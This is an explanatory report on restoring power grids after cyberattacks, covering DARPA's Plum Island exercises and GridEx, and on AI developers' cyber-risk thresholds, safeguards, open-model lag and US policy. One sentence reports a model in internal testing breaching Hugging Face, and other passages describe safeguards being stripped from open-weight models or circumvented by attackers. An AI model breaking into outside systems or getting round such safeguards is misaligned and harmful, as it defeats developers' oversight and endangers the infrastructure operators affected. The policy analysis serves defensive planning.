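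60 × 0.05 / (2 × 4) = 0.375 Hz per second

If the generators increase their output steadily and take two seconds to match the new load, the frequency drops by about 0.4 Hz. A block of 20 per cent would lower it by 1.5 Hz, to 58.5 Hz, and automatic load shedding would disconnect customers again. Blocks also have to be smaller than normal demand suggests, because refrigerators and heaters all switch on together after a long outage. A neighbourhood that usually draws 5 MW might draw 10 MW.

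Finally, operators join the islands they have restarted. Before closing the breaker between two islands, they have to match the voltages and frequencies and wait until the two alternating currents are in step. If one island runs at 60 Hz and the other at 60.05 Hz, the angle between them changes by 360 × 0.05 = 18 degrees a second. They come into step once every 20 seconds and stay within 10 degrees of each other for about 1.1 seconds. Closing the breaker at the wrong moment can damage generators, so relays normally block it.

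### When operators cannot trust the computers

Operators can usually trust their screens after an ordinary blackout, but they may not be able to after a cyberattack. A screen might show power at a substation that has none, so nobody would send a crew there. The intruder may also still be in the network and switch off equipment as soon as the operators restore it.

Operators therefore have to check a substation before relying on it. Crews compare the readings on the screen with a separate meter, inspect the relays and controllers, and reconnect them only to a clean network. These checks slow the early steps of a black start, when the first generators depend on a few substations.

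Losing the central software also delays restoration, because operators use it to predict whether reconnecting the next line or block of customers will push voltage or frequency outside safe limits. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) explains that without it, engineers could spend weeks modeling tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, funded a prototype at Carnegie Mellon University that does this in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop.

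*SUGAR-R* (Pandey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes software for restoring a grid without central control. The software checks a planned cranking path against live voltages, currents and frequency, changes the path if necessary, and helps operators synchronise two islands. It still needs trustworthy measurements, so it would not replace the crews' separate meters.

Restoration also depends on communications. *Talking After Lights Out* (Janak, Chee and colleagues, 2021) calls voice communication the most important link in an emergency, because people have to coordinate each step. But many utilities lease lines from telephone and internet companies, whose networks also need electricity. Once those companies' batteries and generators run out, the lines needed to restart the grid won't work until the grid is supplying power again.

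Janak and colleagues built an emergency network to get round this problem. Staff bring a small computer in a weatherproof box to each substation, where it connects to the others by radio, fibre or whatever else is available. The network carries voice, text and control signals. Each utility has its own isolated part of the network, and crews connect a device only after inspecting it. Calls within a substation still work if the link to the outside fails.

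### DARPA's exercises on Plum Island

The emergency network was part of RADICS, a DARPA programme to restart a grid while attackers were still active. The programme began with a $77 million funding announcement in 2015 and aimed to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*.

DARPA ran seven exercises between 2017 and 2020, using a purpose-built grid on Plum Island, New York, with miniature substations, real power lines and commonly used control equipment. Volunteers from utilities worked with researchers to restore power while a team of expert hackers tried to stop them.

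In the November 2018 exercise, the fictional grid had been down for a month, long enough to exhaust the backup batteries. One of two utilities had to keep a critical building supplied above all else, while the other built a cranking path to help it. Inflatable figures on the building's roof showed whether the power was on.

The utility first restored power to the building by sending workers to operate switches by hand, as Ukraine's crews had done in 2015. The teams also completed the cranking path. But by the second-last day they were struggling to synchronise the two utilities' grids, according to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*. Some of the 40 or 50 breakers were compromised, and researchers sometimes mistook normal activity for an attack. The organisers then released data-wiping software, which forced the teams to rebuild much of their network configuration.

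Independent sensors helped most with the problem of trust, because they gave the teams clear readings of where power was flowing. One experimental sensor detected unusual software on a controller by measuring the controller's radio emissions, so it did not rely on the controller's own reports. In its first exercise the sensor was too fragile and poorly tuned for real conditions, but by the last it was reliable enough to send useful alerts.

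Tim Yardley, who led work on the test grid, explains in the University of Illinois' *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* that some of the other tools relied on assumptions that probably would not hold in a real emergency. Repeating the exercises every six months gave the researchers a chance to find such problems. By the final five-day exercise, in October 2020, the test grid had three utilities, and staff from utilities and the National Guard, rather than the researchers, operated the tools.

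DARPA concluded that the tools could catch threats on a grid, but acknowledged that responders had no good way to see what an infected grid device was doing and repair it. SRI International, a research institute, designed a physical port for this purpose, but manufacturers would have to build it into their equipment.

DARPA's assessment of its own programme includes no restoration times, so it is unclear whether the teams could have met the seven-day goal. The exercises also took place before AI agents could break into well-protected networks. A similar test grid would be a good place to try those agents against human defenders.

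### What the GridEx exercises found

NERC runs a much larger exercise called GridEx every two years. Participants work from their own offices and control rooms, responding to simulated cyber and physical attacks without disconnecting real customers. GridEx mainly tests plans, decisions and coordination, whereas RADICS tested whether equipment and tools worked. More than 250 organisations took part in 2023, and SecurityWeek reports that participation rose by nearly 50 per cent for GridEx VIII in November 2025.

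The latest lessons were released on 2 March 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. NERC recommended better communication between the organisations that oversee regional grids and the council that links utility executives with the government, so they can stay in contact during a large emergency. It also advised military bases and utilities to agree on which defence sites need power and what would happen if those sites lost it.

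Utility Dive reports that in one part of the scenario, drones attacked a nuclear plant's switchyard and a transformer station. Utilities still have to rely on the authorities to stop drones in flight, but a law signed in December 2025 gives state and local police more power to do so.

Participants in an earlier GridEx agreed that losing communications "would essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to Utility Dive. Utilities have satellite phones and mobile radios, but these help only if people at both ends have them, keep them charged and know whom to call.

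*Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (2026), by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, recommends planning four methods of communication: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. It warns that a system-wide loss needs a different plan from an isolated fault. A utility whose office phones, mobile phones and internet calls all depend on one telecoms company may lose all three at once. A radio system with its own power would be a better fourth method than another phone contract.

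A fuel shortage can also stop restoration. Black-start generators, repair trucks and telephone sites may all need diesel at the same time, and suppliers may have promised the same delivery to several of them. An exercise can reveal this if the utility invites its fuel supplier and asks which customer would get the first delivery.

### What each preparation buys

The figures below are illustrative, apart from the survey result and the transformer delivery time.

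| Preparation | Time it could buy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | At least 2 days for 15 per cent of survey respondents | Trained staff |
| Compatible spare transformer | A wait of 1 to several weeks instead of about 2.5 years | Transport and a suitable site |
| Clean backups and borrowed specialists | About 6 days to restore 200 controllers instead of 25 | Finding a version the intruder has not changed |
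| Diesel for a hospital | 3 days, or about 4.5 with a third of the load switched off | Deliveries and generator faults |
| Priority supply | Continuous power for essential services | Shorter supply for everyone else |

A spare transformer helps only if its voltage and connections fit and a crew can move it. In a US government trial in 2012, crews took specially designed transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them working within a week. Conventional units are often heavier and take longer. Utilities can share spares, but one long-standing US arrangement applies after a terrorist attack that leads the president to declare an emergency. If nobody knows what caused the damage, utilities may need another agreement to get a spare quickly.

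Utilities already lend each other crews after storms. When Hurricane Isaias struck the south-eastern US in October 2026, about 950,000 customers were without power at the peak. As the third day of recovery began, 160,000 were still without power (Walton, 2026, *160K customers without power in Southeastern US as Hurricane Isaias recovery enters*). If the number fell steadily over two days, the outages totaled about 1.1 million customer-days, or 20 times the loss in Ukraine in 2015. Utilities are therefore used to large restoration jobs, at least when the storm has passed and they can see the damage.

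Cyber specialists are harder to borrow, because a company that fears it will be attacked next may be unwilling to lend its own, and those who do come need time to learn an unfamiliar control system. The electric power industry has a Cyber Mutual Assistance programme for sharing them, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII simulation exercise tests electric power industry's response to threats*.

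Borrowed specialists could still speed up the recovery of controllers. Suppose a plant has 200 controllers, and a team needs three hours to reload and test each one, for a total of 600 team-hours. Two teams working 12 hours a day would need 25 days. Eight teams would need just over six days, and could begin with the most important controllers.

All this assumes clean backups. If a company keeps 30 daily copies and an intruder changed a program 60 days ago, every copy contains the change. The company should also keep an offline copy of the program from each authorised update, along with the software and passwords needed to load it. Operators at the smaller Polish heat and power plant reloaded programs while the attackers were still in the network, so a company also needs a safe network before it restores from a backup.

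Suppose the hospital has 9,000 litres of usable fuel and its generator burns 3,000 litres a day, so the fuel lasts three days. If switching off a third of the load cut fuel use by a third, the fuel would last another day and a half. In practice the saving would be smaller because generators are less efficient at low output.

A telephone exchange with eight hours of battery may need power before a hospital with three days of diesel, especially if restoration crews depend on the exchange. Fuel terminals and the compressors that supply gas to power plants may also come early, since they help restore power to other customers. In an emergency, the US energy secretary can override a utility's normal restoration order. Participants in the 2018 exercise practised using this authority.

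Protecting essential services may take fairly little power from other customers. In the earlier example, the damaged town needed 180 MW but had only 100 MW, enough to give every customer power for about 13 hours a day. If hospitals and water pumps needing 20 MW had continuous power, the remaining customers would share 80 MW instead of their usual 160 MW. They would have power for 12 hours a day, about 80 minutes less than if everyone shared equally.

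### Spending on prevention or recovery

Suppose a utility can afford one of two investments at the same price. Stronger network separation would make an attack less likely to cause an outage, while better backups and emergency radios would shorten the outage. The utility can compare them by expected customer-days lost:

expected loss per year = yearly chance of an outage × customers affected × days without power

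Without either investment, there is a 5 per cent chance each year of an attack that leaves 200,000 customers without power for five days:

0.05 × 200,000 × 5 = 50,000 customer-days a year

Prevention cuts the chance of an outage to 3 per cent, which avoids 20,000 customer-days of lost supply a year. Faster recovery cuts the length of an outage to 3.5 days, which avoids 15,000. Prevention avoids more because it reduces the chance by 40 per cent, whereas faster recovery reduces the length by 30 per cent. If attacks were twice as likely, both figures would double, so prevention would still avoid more.

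But backups and radios can also help after a storm. Suppose storms have a 20 per cent yearly chance of cutting off 200,000 customers for two days, and the recovery investment shortens those outages by a tenth. That would prevent another 8,000 customer-days of outage a year on average.

| Situation | Saved by prevention | Saved by recovery | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only | 20,000 | 15,000 | Prevention |
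| Attacks and storms | 20,000 | 23,000 | Recovery |
| Attacks and storms, with a 10 per cent chance of attack | 40,000 | 38,000 | Prevention |
| Attacks only, but better attackers mean prevention cuts the chance only to 4 per cent | 10,000 | 15,000 | Recovery |
| Attacks only, but destroyed equipment means recovery saves only half a day | 20,000 | 5,000 | Prevention |

With storms included, the two investments are equal when the yearly chance of an attack, *p*, satisfies:

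400,000*p* = 300,000*p* + 8,000

This gives *p* = 0.08, so recovery is better when the chance is below 8 per cent and prevention is better when it is above. A utility that does not know whether the chance is 1 or 5 per cent can therefore still choose recovery.

Buying both saves less than the sum of their separate savings. Once prevention has reduced the expected loss from attacks to 30,000 customer-days, shortening the outage by 30 per cent saves 9,000 instead of 15,000. The storm savings stay the same.

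Counting customer-days also gives the fifth day of an outage the same weight as the first, although hospitals and telephone companies may have run out of fuel by then. Suppose each day after the third does three times as much harm as an earlier day. A five-day outage then counts as 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 days, and a 3.5-day outage as 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. Faster recovery would then halve the harm from an attack, while prevention would still reduce it by 40 per cent, so faster recovery does more good even if storms are left out.

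The measure leaves out deaths and injuries, which matter more at a refinery. A refinery whose petrol tank could overflow because of a computer fault should fit the float switch before spending money on faster recovery, which cannot undo an explosion.

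## Deciding what AI developers and governments should do

Refineries can install safeguards such as float switches, but AI developers and governments decide how capable an AI model must become before its developer restricts it, and who gets to use a strong model first. Several of them changed their rules in 2026.

### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a framework that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and the precautions that go with them. Each company judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold.

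OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. The company does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* rates a model as High if it can create working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or if it can give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions, aimed at real-world effects, into companies or industrial sites. An attack on a refinery's controllers would fit the second description, although the definition does not name energy.

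On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. In response, it tested its safeguards more and tightened internal handling, according to Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026). Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its whole safety framework. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The model that breached Hugging Face was in an internal test, so restrictions on customers would not have stopped it. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new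 framework yet.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at "severe scale", which Google does not define in dollars or people affected. Before Google releases such a model, it has to write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal body has to accept it. The cyber section does not mention power grids or refineries.

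Google also recommends protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. It acknowledges that states might want to steal such a model but thinks stronger security isn't worth slowing innovation, partly because defenders can automate their work too. That reasoning is doubtful for power grids and refineries, where installing a fix can take years.

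In April, Google added a lower tier to its framework to cover harm that is significant but not severe. The tier applies to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but not to cyberattacks. If GovAI is right that $10 billion attacks make a better threshold than $100 billion ones, a lower tier for cyberattacks might be useful too.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concern automated research and sabotage by AI systems. It mentions energy only as a field in which automated research could upset the balance of power between countries. The policy covers extreme risks, such as threats to human existence, so even a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people might not qualify.

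Anthropic does take precautions outside this policy against cyberattacks. S&P Global (2026) reported that it limited its Mythos model to certain groups partly because of cybersecurity concerns. But outsiders cannot use the policy to check when Anthropic would restrict a model this way again.

| Framework | Cyber ability that triggers action | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Attacks on well-defended systems, or help with stealthy company or industrial intrusions | Reduce the risks before release |
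| OpenAI, Critical | A higher level, which OpenAI could not rule out for Astra | Also have safeguards during development |
| Google | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Write a safety case before release and protect the weights |
| Anthropic | None in this policy | Nothing specific to cyberattacks |

Outside critics consider these thresholds loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High level vague and notes that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tier but criticises Google's reliance on its own judgement.

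### How reliable the safeguards are

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They also run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers. In addition, developers look for suspicious patterns in an account's activity, and staff can then suspend the account. In a 2024 plan, Anthropic (2026) combined several of these measures in four layers, though mainly against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse.

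Cyber requests are harder to sort than most because a utility's security team and an intruder may ask the same question about the same controller. Developers can verify defenders and give them fewer restrictions, but a small utility with no security staff may find it hard to qualify.

Monitoring a whole intrusion should work better than judging requests one at a time. Suppose an attacker makes 20 harmful requests and the developer has a 10 per cent chance of detecting each one. If the chances are independent, the developer detects at least one with a probability of:

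1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88, or 88 per cent

Detection helps only if the developer acts before the attacker has what they need.

There is little outside evidence on how well the safeguards work. AISI switched them off for the Zero Energy test. Refusals delayed many participants in the RAND trial, but the attacker at the Mexican water utility still got extensive help from two commercial products. Both cases involved older models, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of the cyber safeguards on the closed models of late 2026. A plant's owner should therefore expect the safeguards to slow or expose some attackers, but not count on them to keep attackers out.

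### The months before open models catch up

These safeguards work only on closed models, which customers access through the developer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take back the downloaded copy. When AISI tested two open-weight models in 2026, their safeguards barely hindered it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

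The two ends of the range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from February. In longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI puts less weight on the longer tests because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what an intruder in a utility's network would have to do. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on a long simulated attack but cost about $1.19 a run, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for the Claude models.

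Open models' lag gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can use similar abilities without safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both made large advances in April 2026. If the lag has held, open models would have caught up between August and November. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those advances, but a utility should not assume it still has time.

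| Task | Time needed | Does it fit into four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Take a controller off the public internet | Days or weeks in many cases | Usually |
| Assess a grid security patch, then install it or plan around it | Up to 70 days under US grid rules | Yes |
| Update a refinery controller at the next four-yearly shutdown | 2 years on average | Rarely |
| Approve and introduce a new grid standard | 45 months in the recent virtualisation case | No |

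If a refinery unit shuts down every 48 months, the chance that a shutdown falls within a given four-month window is 4 / 48, or about 8 per cent, and within a seven-month window about 15 per cent. Most refineries therefore need measures they can take while the plant is running, such as closing unused remote connections and turning controllers' key switches to "run".

Open models also help defenders. A utility can run one on its own computers without sending plant data to a supplier or opening a permanent internet connection. Avoiding both matters in operational technology (OT).

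The lag may also affect how long developers keep their own restrictions. Google's framework lets the company consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case releasing its own model adds less risk. By that reasoning, Google has less cause to restrict its model once an open model catches up.

### What utilities have received

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave CISA 30 days to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as local utilities, get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. It gave the Treasury the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

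The order also created a voluntary scheme for early access. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests, which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers can give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. It directed officials to check whether existing grant programmes had money to spare but provided no new funds.

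The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. S&P Global also describes a programme from the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities. The Department of Energy pays for the programme, which assesses a utility's security, including its OT. The association extended the first application deadline by a month so that more utilities could take part.

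In February, OpenAI began its own pilot of trusted access for cyber defence and offered $10 million in credits for using its models, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in the Zero Energy test was $168. At that price, $10 million would pay for about 60,000 runs, so the cost of using a model is unlikely to be the main obstacle for defenders.

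The public record so far mostly covers the launches of these schemes. It is unclear how many utilities have used a strong model through them, or how many flaws in plant equipment anyone has fixed as a result. Michael Coe of the public power association told S&P Global that industry and government must be able to develop and apply fixes as fast as AI finds flaws. If a model found 60 flaws in a week and a utility's only engineer could fix five a week, fixing them all would take 12 weeks, most of a four-month window.

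### The emergency order on grid equipment

The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), signed on 26 August, concerns foreign-made equipment. It mentions AI only as one reason the country depends more on electricity. The stated fears are that the equipment could give a foreign government hidden access, or that a supplier could stop deliveries.

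The order lets the energy secretary block purchases of equipment from suppliers controlled by certain foreign governments if the equipment poses an undue risk. It covers a long list of equipment, including transformers, batteries, protective relays, programmable logic controllers and safety instrumented systems. The secretary can also make utilities isolate or replace equipment they already own, after considering whether secure replacements are available. The Department of Energy has until 24 December to publish any rules it needs.

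The concern is reasonable because a hidden way into many identical devices would be a serious shared weakness. But a purchasing rule doesn't protect devices left open to the internet, like those in the July water attacks. The order also doesn't cover refineries or local distribution, the part of the grid that attackers switched off in Ukraine in 2015. Replacing transformers could temporarily weaken the grid, since new ones take more than two years to arrive.

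### Restricting models or arming defenders

Restricting access to a strong model delays attackers, but only by a few months if open models keep catching up. The delay is most useful if defenders spend it securing their systems.

One argument for broad release is that a developer can withdraw a closed model if people misuse it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expects small-scale misuse to come first and be noticed before anything large happens. That is plausible for fraud or data theft but less reassuring for the grid, where intruders may keep their access secret for months and withdrawing the model would not remove them.

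Giving every utility early access would also be a mistake, because each extra partner could leak the model or have its account used by an intruder. Equipment manufacturers should come first because they can fix a flaw in a controller that hundreds of plants use, while a small utility can often only report the flaw and wait. Large grid operators and refiners could follow. Smaller utilities may benefit more from a specialist who uses the model for them.

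Giving manufacturers a head start of a month or two would be a fairly small burden, so GovAI's objection to burdensome precautions hardly applies. It would also help hospitals and factories that use the same equipment.

### Requiring security or paying for it

In November, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. Its paper, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and argues that keeping essential services running should be a central aim of US AI security policy. The recommendations include stronger basic security and AI defences suited to operational technology. According to The IT Nerd, they also include stricter requirements for manufacturers to build in security, protection for equipment that nobody can patch, and more money for operators that cannot afford security.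 The coalition's members include companies that sell industrial security, so they would gain from new rules and grants.

In October the coalition had also asked CISA for binding rules, but only for OT that federal agencies own (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). Those agencies use more than 8,000 buildings, with their own power, water and access systems. Starting with federal systems would let the government learn what such rules cost before imposing them on anyone else, but it would not protect privately owned refineries.

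The best mix of rules and funding depends on the operator's size. Suppose basic protection costs $50,000 for any water system. That is 63 cents per resident in Plymouth, which has about 80,000 people, but $29 in Braham, which has about 1,700. A rule without funding could leave a town like Braham choosing between security and other repairs. Lawsuits can also stop such rules, as they did the EPA's inspection plan.

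Refinery owners, unlike small utilities, can usually pay for their own security. A rule that applied to every refinery, including inland ones, would stop competitors from saving money by neglecting security. Governments should therefore set stricter security requirements for refineries and large utilities, and spend public money mainly on small utilities.

### Publishing flaws or waiting for a fix

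Publishing a flaw in a controller warns the plants that use the controller but also shows attackers where to look. Keeping the flaw secret protects those plants only until an attacker finds it too.

Suppose a manufacturer needs six months to prepare a fix, and attackers have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the flaw themselves. The chance that they find it before the fix is ready is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. If AI raises the monthly chance to 15 per cent, the six-month chance rises to about 62 per cent. Keeping a flaw secret for a long time therefore makes less sense as attackers' AI models improve.

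Warning operators privately is a possible compromise, but the warning may leak. If 1,000 operators receive the details and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent. Gold Eagle could reduce that danger by telling operators which device to isolate without explaining how the flaw works. An attacker would learn less from a leak, and the plant could act on the warning without waiting for a shutdown.

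If attackers are already using a flaw, agencies should publish a warning and any workaround at once, since secrecy would mainly keep defenders uninformed. If the manufacturer no longer supports the equipment, agencies shouldn't wait for a fix before telling owners to isolate or replace it, because no fix is coming.
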